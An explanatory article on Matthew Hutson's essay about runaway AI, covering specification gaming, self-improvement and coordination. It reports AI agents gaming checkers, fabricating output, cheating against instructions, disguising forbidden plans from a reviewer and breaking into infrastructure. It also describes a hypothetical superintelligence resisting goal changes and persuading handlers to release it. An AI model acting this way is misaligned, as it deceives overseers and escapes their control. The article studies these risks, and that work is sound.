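# Matthew Hutson's New Yorker essay "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?" (2023)

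## The essay, its author and the people it quotes

The New Yorker published "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?", an essay by the science writer Matthew Hutson, in May 2023. It is about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will outgrow human control, and whether anyone could prevent that. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, had released the chatbot ChatGPT the previous November and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. This account is based on an interview Hutson gave about the essay and on what other people published about it.

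The interview, WhoWhatWhy's *Are We Creating the Species That Will Replace Us?*, is a podcast with a transcript and dates from when the essay was in the magazine's current issue. By the evening of 17 May, readers of the community site MetaFilter were arguing about the essay in a thread with the same title, *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* (2023).

Hutson studied cognitive neuroscience, the science of how brains produce thought, as an undergraduate at Brown University, and then took a master's in science writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His master's thesis, subtitled "Computing Beethoven's Tenth", was about AI and musical creativity, according to MIT's profile page *Matthew Hutson*. He is a former news editor of Psychology Today, as Fundación Bankinter's *Matthew Hutson* notes, and the author of *The 7 Laws of Magical Thinking*. He has followed AI research for years as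 a reporter but does not build the systems himself, so the essay's technical points are only as reliable as the people he consulted.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people in most kinds of thinking. Hutson told the podcast's host, Jeff Schechtman, that people once thought chess was a good measure of general intelligence. Then Deep Blue, the first program to beat the best human player, won largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, and it turned out that a program can play superb chess and be good at nothing else. Hutson says an AGI would have people's common sense about the physical and social world and could do most jobs. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every kind of thinking.

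The singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses people and escapes their control. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, popularised the idea in 1993. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* recounts that Vinge expected the necessary technology within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. He also thought that enhanced human brains might bring about the singularity instead of machines. One reader in the MetaFilter thread remarked that Hutson frames the singularity as a bad thing from the start, whereas earlier enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had seemed to look forward to it. The definition includes both greater ability and loss of control, but AI might surpass people and still do as they ask. Much of the disagreement over the essay's question is about whether greater ability would lead to loss of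 control.

Writers on AI call the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff", and they nickname a very fast one "FOOM". In her Gradient essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai complained that the term had appeared "uncritically" in The New Yorker. She was most likely referring to Hutson's essay.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue, but definitions differ over which people. Dai cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a system aligned if it serves the aims of those who build it, and Paul Christiano, formerly the head of OpenAI's alignment team, who calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what some given human wants. A system that faithfully helped a criminal would meet Christiano's definition. Hutson's definition is more demanding. In a passage that a contributor to the online forum LessWrong copied into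 *AI Alignment in The New Yorker*, he writes that alignment includes "instilling moral values, or their machine equivalents", which raises the question of whose morals to instil.

### Hutson's line of thought in the interview

Hutson began with the fact that AI keeps surprising the people who make it. A machine-learning system finds patterns in large amounts of data, and these are so numerous and subtle that its makers cannot tell how it works by inspecting it. Language models are harder still to understand because nobody has read all the text they are trained on. They learn to predict the next word, so they produce text that sounds plausible whether or not it is true. Hutson said users were posting new feats of ChatGPT on Twitter every day that OpenAI's own staff could not have predicted. He added that attendance and the number of papers at AI conferences had grown exponentially for about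 a decade, that investors were pouring in money, and that people had come to think the singularity was more likely and closer than they had before.

This evidence is mixed. Papers and money measure effort, which can grow faster than results. The surprises are more relevant to the essay's question, because it is hard to promise that a system is safe without being able to predict what it will do. But an unexpected ability to write poems does not show that a system could slip out of control. Hutson gave no figures for the changing estimates. Popular Science cites a survey of 738 researchers from mid-2022, before ChatGPT appeared, in which 33 percent rated an outcome like the singularity "likely" or "quite likely" and 47 percent rated it "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". The survey is a useful baseline, but it cannot confirm the shift that Hutson described.

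Hutson also described the difficulty of telling a machine what to do. If you ask a household robot to fetch coffee as quickly as possible, he said, it might run through a wall or step on the cat because you did not think to forbid it. Nobody can list all the exceptions in advance, and a cleverer machine will be better at finding the ones left out. A machine that works for rewards may likewise find shortcuts to the reward, which Hutson compared to teaching to the test. The essay's paper-clip and boat-race examples are of this kind. His worry does not depend on the familiar story, which he also mentioned, of a machine that forms its own goals and decides to get rid of people. A machine trying to help could misunderstand what people value and find a loophole that ended in human extinction.

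When Schechtman brought up alignment, Hutson replied, "Whose values?" People disagree about how to weigh safety against freedom, for instance. Even if they agreed, he went on, they could never spell out what the machine should do in every situation, because the list of rules would be infinite. He also pointed out that language models had already produced false or discriminatory statements, and that facial recognition had worked less well for some groups than for others.

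The infinite list is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the makers of chatbots do not write out rules for every case. Dai explains the method they used at the time. After a model produces two answers to the same question, a person picks the better one (for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, another AI does the picking). A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer, and its predictions are used to correct the first model. The disagreement about values remains, however, because the method yields something like an average of what the judges liked. Dai also suspects that it makes chatbots sound good without changing their underlying capabilities. If that is right, the loophole problem remains in a different form, because a chatbot's answers can win approval without deserving it.

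Hutson also talked about AI that improves AI, and named two existing techniques. In meta-learning, an algorithm learns how to learn, much as a pupil who gets good advice on studying will do better in every later subject. In neural architecture search, researchers use AI algorithms to look for better AI algorithms. Both speed up research, but people still choose the task and decide what to do with the result. Recursive self-improvement is a larger thing: AI improves AI, and each gain helps to produce the next. Hutson got from the one to the other by way of AGI. A system as capable as people would be as good as they are at programming, "including programming itself", and from there progress could feed on itself and accelerate very quickly. (The transcript has him calling this a "boom" scenario, after the sound effect of a comic-book superhero taking off. He almost certainly said "FOOM".)

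He was not sure that any of this would happen. He said that AGI may never arrive, and that AI will perhaps always be worse than people at some things, just as people are worse than ants at following pheromones. Hutson has since reported a case that fits this remark. An article listed in Scientific American's *Matthew Hutson* is about a superhuman program for the board game Go that people could defeat once they had learned its weaknesses from another AI.

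Hutson also did not expect a clear point at which AI would reach the human level. He thought the language models of 2023 could already pass for human in a short typed conversation, which is the test associated with the mathematician Alan Turing. Yet whenever AI passes a test, someone points to another thing it cannot do. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Popular Science that AGI and the singularity are hard to examine empirically without a consistent definition. Singh's complaint is fair, but it does little to weaken Hutson's account, in which AI gradually passes the human level while people still argue about what AGI means. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to stop just short of AGI, because there would be no agreed sign of when to stop.

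On the question in the essay's title, Hutson told WhoWhatWhy that preventing the singularity is probably easy technically, because people could just stop using computers. But they won't, because they like what computers do for them, and AI is especially attractive. Companies stand to make enormous sums, governments fear falling behind other governments, and scientists are curious and also want grants and tenure. AI may also improve medicine, so few people want to shut it all down. There is also a coordination problem, in which all would gain by holding back but each gains by carrying on. Hutson said no country will pause when it knows that others might continue and come to dominate the world. Even with a treaty, someone could build a self-improving AI in a bedroom, and it could escape.

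That last worry differs from the rest. A treaty that countries could check would ease some of their fear of one another, but it would do nothing about an inventor whom nobody is watching. If someone could realistically build such a system in a bedroom, no agreement between governments could be enough. But the strongest models of 2023 came from very rich companies (Dai mentions that Anthropic was raising hundreds of millions of dollars at a time), and a few rich companies are much easier to regulate than every bedroom in the world. Hutson's case for pessimism is stronger where it relies on rivalry and profit.

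Near the end, Schechtman raised an idea from the essay, that AI might be the next stage of evolution. "That's one way to look at it," Hutson answered. He said that if AI came to exceed people in many ways, and could maintain itself, reproduce and spread, it would meet many definitions of life. It might then drive people to extinction, on purpose or as a side effect, and people would be "in a sense, obsolete". He immediately qualified "obsolete", saying that human beings may have value apart from their usefulness. His remark is conditional, and it doesn't endorse the outcome, since a successor in the evolutionary sense need not be an improvement.

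### What readers quoted from the essay

Some of Hutson's best-phrased remarks, such as those about the coffee robot and the ants, are recorded only in the podcast interview and may not appear in the essay. The passages available from the essay itself are those that readers copied out. The LessWrong contributor describes an article centred on whether the singularity is near and whether it is inevitable. *AI Alignment in The New Yorker* does not name Hutson, but it contains the same sentence about paper clips that MetaFilter readers quoted from the essay. It also quotes Hutson's phrase for the trouble with goals, the "King Midas problem", in which you may get exactly what you asked for and find that you did not want it. Alignment research, he writes, has found that even fairly simple systems "can break bad in bizarre ways". He makes much the same point in the interview.

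In the MetaFilter thread, one reader defended the essay by citing its mention of "thousands of labs around the world", which the reader thought were too many for any law to control. Another quoted a passage in which Hutson writes that calls for a halt are still rare enough to make news, and that almost nobody in the field wants a world like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where people have outlawed thinking machines. Hutson then asks why researchers who fear a catastrophe keep edging toward it.

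### The people in the essay

The answer in that passage comes from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who had led a research team at OpenAI. Clune told Hutson that ever more powerful AI would arrive whatever he did, and that he aimed to help its development go as well as possible. On the *Press Coverage* page of his website, Clune lists the essay among articles that covered his laboratory or sought his comments. The Vector Institute's *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems* reported that before the essay appeared he was working toward AI that endlessly improves itself, which he thought might be the fastest path to human-like general intelligence.

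Clune has kept to both halves of his answer. *Jeff Clune CV* lists a 2024 paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, several papers on self-improving AI, and his part in founding an organisation called Recursive in January 2026. His reasoning is hard to fault for one person, but when many capable researchers reason the same way, they help bring about what each of them regards as inevitable.

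Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, represents the other side. In the university's short notice about his appearance in the essay, Hanson says that people worry too much about the singularity and that AI would not be able "to push a button and destroy the universe". He had already argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that it was the wrong moment to put much effort into the risks of AI.

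When Hutson considers how far a complete shutdown might have to go, he cites a *Time* editorial by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI catastrophe for about two decades. In the editorial, Yudkowsky was willing to accept air strikes on data centres.

The evidence for two more names comes from passing remarks by MetaFilter readers. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The other is Bostrom, who taught at Oxford and whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make the subject respectable. The New Yorker had featured his work before, as Conn noted in *From The New Yorker* (2015).

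The LessWrong contributor also lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, as people Hutson mentions, though he may not quote them. Russell is the lead author of a standard AI textbook. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the approach most closely associated with him starts from the observation that any list of goals for a machine ends up incomplete. Quanta's example is a self-driving car that stalls in a San Francisco street because it is safely avoiding a plastic bag.

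Hutson may have spoken to others too, but of these seven, the published accounts identify only Hanson as a sceptic. He is an economist, so most of the technical authority is on the worried side. Readers on MetaFilter noticed that the essay leaves out Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender. LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta and as eminent in the field as Hinton, did not share Hinton's alarm. Gebru and Bender are researchers who criticise the harm that companies do with AI now.

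## Thought experiments and tests of machines that pursue the wrong goal

Schechtman asked Hutson about three examples in the essay: a machine that makes paper clips, a boat-racing game and the "dog treat problem". All three are cases of specification gaming, in which a machine meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. Researchers also call this "reward hacking", especially when the goal is a score the machine receives in training. The examples are very different as evidence. The paper clips exist only in a thought experiment, the boat race happened in a video game, and the dog treat problem has since appeared in ChatGPT.

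### The paperclip maximizer

On WhoWhatWhy, Hutson describes someone who wants to sell paper clips and orders a robot to make as many as it can. The robot realises that people contain atoms it could use, and the cleverer it is, the better it will be at taking people apart. The example goes back to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips.

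1. A well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence, which ends up with the sole aim of making as many paper clips as possible. This assumes that great intelligence can go with any goal, however silly, and that nobody catches the mistake in time.
2. The machine resists any attempt to change its goal, because if it came to want something else it would make fewer paper clips. This assumes a machine with one definite top goal, which it pursues consistently. Bostrom grants that people are not like this.
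3. Nobody can stop it. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence could well be unrivalled, since it would plan better than people and invent technologies they lack. Even on an isolated computer, it might talk its handlers into letting it out. This assumes a very large lead over people and over other machines.
4. It turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paper-clip factories. This assumes that the goal has no upper limit, and that the machine has no other aim, such as sparing people, to weigh against the next paper clip.

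Anyone who grants all these assumptions has to accept the outcome, and the argument is useful because none of them involves malice. But a thought experiment cannot show that its assumptions are true. The single top goal is the most doubtful assumption for today's chatbots, because their makers train them on many examples and judgements and never write one final goal into them. Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because by the same reasoning a friendly machine would keep itself friendly.

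A machine clever enough to take over the world would, one could object, know that nobody wanted it to. This is a good objection to Hutson's version, in which the robot is trying to help. Bostrom even suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to work out what they meant by a request. But the objection does not refute his own example, because a machine could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue paper clips.

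### The boat race

The boat race is almost certainly the one in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a game that most people would take to be about finishing a boat race quickly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

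The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

An invented example shows how a boat can score more by circling than by finishing the race. Suppose a race lasts 100 seconds. Finishing earns 100 points, and ten targets along the course are worth 10 points each. A boat that hits them all and finishes just in time earns 100 + (10 × 10) = 200 points. In a lagoon beside the course, three more targets worth 10 points each reappear every ten seconds. A boat that circles there for the whole race earns 10 × (3 × 10) = 300 points. The program is trained only to earn points, so it learns to circle.

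The designers could raise the prize for finishing above 200 points, and racing would then score higher than circling. But if someone later lengthened the race to 200 seconds, circling would score 600 and the prize would be too small again. DeepMind (2020) traces the boat's behaviour to bonuses for steps along the way, which can change the best strategy. Such bonuses are safe if they add up to zero around a loop. For example, if the boat gained a point for every metre towards the finish and lost one for every metre back, a full circle would score nothing.

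That repair works because the designers already know about the lagoon. A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that they could rule out every such loophole in advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a score hackable if some change in behaviour can raise it while making the real objective worse. They proved that if a program may choose its actions with any probabilities it likes, a score that ranks behaviour differently from the real objective is always hackable, except in the trivial case where one of the two is constant. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, and a given program may never find it. Safe scores do exist when the set of strategies is limited.

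The boat race shows that specification gaming happens, even in a simple program. A single example cannot show how often it happens or how much harm it would do in a far more capable system. OpenAI remarked that imperfect measures often work well, and thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### The dog treat problem

Human feedback can also teach a machine the wrong goal. Hutson said a machine might deceive people to earn "treats," the rewards it gets in training. Suppose people show a chatbot their business plans, most of them bad. They give honest criticism a thumbs-up half the time and warm praise one 70 percent of the time. Training on those ratings will make praise more likely, whether or not the plans deserve it, and the chatbot need not intend to deceive anyone. The ratings measure whether an answer pleased the user, and users who ask for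 an opinion on a plan probably can't judge it reliably themselves.

Something close to this happened in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

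The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. The episode is better evidence for Hutson's worry than the boat race, since it involved a real product and careful engineers. People also noticed the failure and reversed it within days.

Hutson's further point about whose values count is that better judges would still disagree with one another. He said that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid robots to do harm, but that it is unclear what counts as harm. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default personality "can't capture every preference". Bostrom thought a superintelligence should benefit at least all humans, and warned that its makers might build it to serve only themselves. He added that if the benefits were vast enough, even a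 tiny share would give everyone a very good life, so the exact division might matter less. This disagreement is separate from specification gaming, which can happen even when everyone agrees on the goal, as when the boat-racing program went round in circles instead of finishing the race.

### Specification gaming in current models

The boat race now has a version for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a small race track drawn in text, without telling them the goal or how the scoring worked. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping back and forth between two squares to collect a reward, even after noting that it was doing so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned more of the visible reward (about 24 points against 9). This makes the resemblance to the original weaker than it looks, because the boat's trick earned more than racing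 would have.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested models on more lifelike jobs in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). In one, a model must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty and the checking program checks only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of the missing article. In another, a customer-service model can choose not to send angry customers the link for rating its work. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

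They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that trained the models to reason step by step. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. A model that had gamed 10 percent of the time would do so 13 to 27 percent of the time after training. This supports Hutson's claim that cleverer machines will be better at finding loopholes, although some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough in a task to cheat.

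Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of late-2026 models, *CheatBench*. They gave AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out long tasks, assignments that clearly called for honest work, and left clues to a way of cheating. Overall scores for nine agents ran from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. After several failures, it wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next step, so misunderstanding can't explain what it did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes agents that ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

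Phan and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents to cheat, so these rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. In a jigsaw-counting task, the checker rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted wrong one, so an honest agent cannot succeed. Scores also depend heavily on wording. Adding "Don't cheat!" cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 47 to 3 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 75 to 59 percent. A low score shows only that an agent didn't take these particular opportunities to cheat.

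On a matched set of tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found. But more capable agents do not necessarily cheat more. Claude Opus 5's cheating rate averaged 49 percent over nine of the ten task categories, while the rate for its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged about 11 percent.

Most of the known harm outside tests has been modest. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on LessWrong, draws on more than three thousand real cases, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. The post plausibly attributes these small losses to the small jobs that people currently give the models. Phan and colleagues cite a more serious incident, though one far short of extinction. In 2026, agents undergoing an evaluation with reduced safeguards broke into research infrastructure and then into a separate company.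 Reward gaming was a contributing factor.

### Using AI to reduce the failures

Training can also reduce such behaviour, and AI can help find out how. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour on one chip for each attempt. The agents shared results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

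For each failure, Chen and colleagues scored a method on three to five tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, a model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, achieved half the possible improvement. They took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method with no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

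On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues had 28 experienced researchers propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

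The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards. In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, since the method chosen for reward hacking passed despite lowering the small model's score on a mathematics test by 10 points. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues linked to more gaming.

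All of this depends on having a test for the failure, and a machine can game that test as it can any other score. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged model so that chance might give it a better score. Others disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

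## Arguments about self-improving AI and whether anyone could stop it

OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering chatbot because its staff had a few days to notice the problem and act. Hutson's larger worry is that the feedback loop he described to WhoWhatWhy, in which AI improves AI, would run too fast for anyone to do the same. That would depend on how much each improvement shortened the wait for the next.

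### Two ways the loop could run

Suppose an AI system's ability doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. However many doublings there are, they all fit within 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24

If an AI system takes 12 months to double its ability and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the system is four times as able after 18 months as it was at the start. It completes its tenth doubling, which makes it about a thousand times as able, about 17 hours before the 24 months are up. If every doubling takes 12 months instead, the system is only four times as able after two years and completes its tenth doubling after ten years, which leaves time to react. But the two systems are equally able after 12 months, so an observer could not yet tell from their ability which path each was on.

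No real system could keep doubling forever, because it would run out of chips, electricity or things to discover. Acceleration can also be much gentler than in the example. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, the whole series would take ten years instead of two.

Better AI speeds up research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out which effect is stronger when the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If algorithms that are 1 percent better bring new improvements more than 1 percent faster, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 percent, growth continues at a steady rate, and below that it slows. In the example above, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which corresponds to 2 percent. At half a percent, each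 doubling would take about 41 percent longer than the last.

In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the figure has been well below 1 percent. AI might be different because its product can do some of the research. To estimate the size of this effect, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on this index. The researchers calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

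Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers had said that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. At 15 percent per point, those gains would have made the engineers about nine times as productive. They think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but also that the benefit per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest value.

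A loop that starts strongly can also run into a bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of computation, each requiring 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that one to 5 units, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI eliminated it, the other 50 would remain, so progress would stop at a factor of two.

The bottleneck that researchers discuss most is the computing power needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how far extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. A later paper they co-wrote calls the findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that better algorithms could ease the bottleneck, since they have reduced the computing power that experiments need before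 and could do so again. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that they did not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Hanson's dissent and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson, the sceptic in Hutson's essay, accepts that machines could make growth much faster. In *Economics of the Singularity*, a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, he pointed out that growth had sped up enormously before. The number of human hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, farming economies about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. He thought machine intelligence could bring another jump of that size, after which the world economy would double every week to every month.

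Hanson disputes that one machine would leave everyone else behind. He and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which people in many places make, sell and copy. He also argued that a capable mind needs a vast stock of detailed knowledge, which no small team could quickly build up alone, even with a clever design. On this view, the feedback loop runs through the whole economy, so rivals keep roughly level and none of them gets the chance to end the world on its own.

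Yudkowsky replied that the economy is a poor guide because the human brains behind its innovations stay much the same, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system making the improvements. He also argued that a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to ability, since human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Hanson answered that people owe their success largely to culture, or learning from one another. This supports his emphasis on sharing, though a machine that could copy its knowledge to thousands of others would share better than people do.

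Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without studying human games and beat its predecessors. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could surpass a large body of human knowledge. Hanson thought it was weak evidence about broader abilities, because Go is a narrow game.

Hanson's March 2023 post *AI Risk, Again* lists what the feared scenario requires. One system must find a way of improving itself that works far better than everyone else's methods and keeps working over a huge range. Its owners must fail to notice or stop it, and it must come to have goals that conflict with theirs. Each condition makes the scenario less likely, and Hanson is right that rapid progress alone would not meet them. However, his argument mainly counts against one machine taking over. People could also lose control to many competing machines,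 even if none was far ahead of the others.

Developments since then partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Today's models learned from a vast amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest, and several companies compete for the lead. But a single general method produced systems that write, program and do mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

### Untested assumptions

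The academic literature often leaves out the material conditions that Hanson's argument depends on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Almost none discussed the chips, data, investment and politics that a runaway AI would need. Many offered numbers instead, and one suggested that AI agents built on language models could bring the chance of an existential catastrophe down to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers make speculation look precise.

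One exception in their collection is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that the singularity would need a long period of accelerating growth, but improvements in hardware are slowing and research is yielding less for the same effort. He considers the prediction of a singularity an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

The criticism of the 81 papers is fair, but a prediction that leaves out bottlenecks can still turn out to be true. Bareis and colleagues collected the papers in September 2024, before most of the evidence on AI-assisted research existed, and they left out the blogs and reports where much of the debate takes place. They also wrongly credit Hanson, along with Yudkowsky, with the view that advanced AI depends on one unprecedented idea, which is much closer to what Hanson was arguing against.

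The writer Freddie deBoer raises a more basic objection in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*. He argues that the singularity has no agreed definition, so no observation could prove a prediction about it wrong. He adds that the scenario requires AI to improve itself, become superintelligent, acquire intentions and then want to destroy humanity. The 15 percent threshold addresses part of his objection, because researchers can measure whether AI's contribution to research is above or below it, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would want.

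### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

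The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main calculation gave 1.9, but that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

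METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but thought that causes other than AI had contributed in late 2025. New techniques can speed up progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to models trained to reason step by step.

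Progress that has doubled in speed could follow either path in the numerical example. If a doubling of ability used to take 12 months and now takes 6, the next could take 3 months or another 6. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a mathematical model, in which progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. So METR's finding does not contradict the estimate of 9 percent, because AI can help a great deal with research without helping enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

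Some observers expect the speed-up to continue. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders cannot easily judge this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

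Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version of its report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

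On 10 November Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An expectation is a sensible trigger for a safety rule, even though it is weaker evidence than a measurement, because a company that waited for proof of a rapid takeoff might have very little time to respond.

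### The coordination problem

If the danger is real, it might seem odd that developers do not slow down. In this invented example, two developers, A and B, can each pause or race. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets A 4 rather than 3 if B pauses, and 2 rather than 1 if B races. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had paused. A promise to pause would not help by itself, because each would gain by breaking it.

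A reliable penalty would change the result. If a developer lost 2 points for racing, A would do better by pausing whether B paused (3 points instead of 2) or raced (1 instead of 0). But inspectors would have to be able to detect racing, and somebody would have to be willing to impose the penalty.

These payoffs also apply only if a developer who races alone gains something by it. Yudkowsky thinks that whoever builds a superintelligence with present methods will die along with everyone else. If both developers believed this, racing alone would be worth 0 to them instead of 4, and each would willingly pause as long as the other did. Much of the disagreement about whether people can cooperate therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is.

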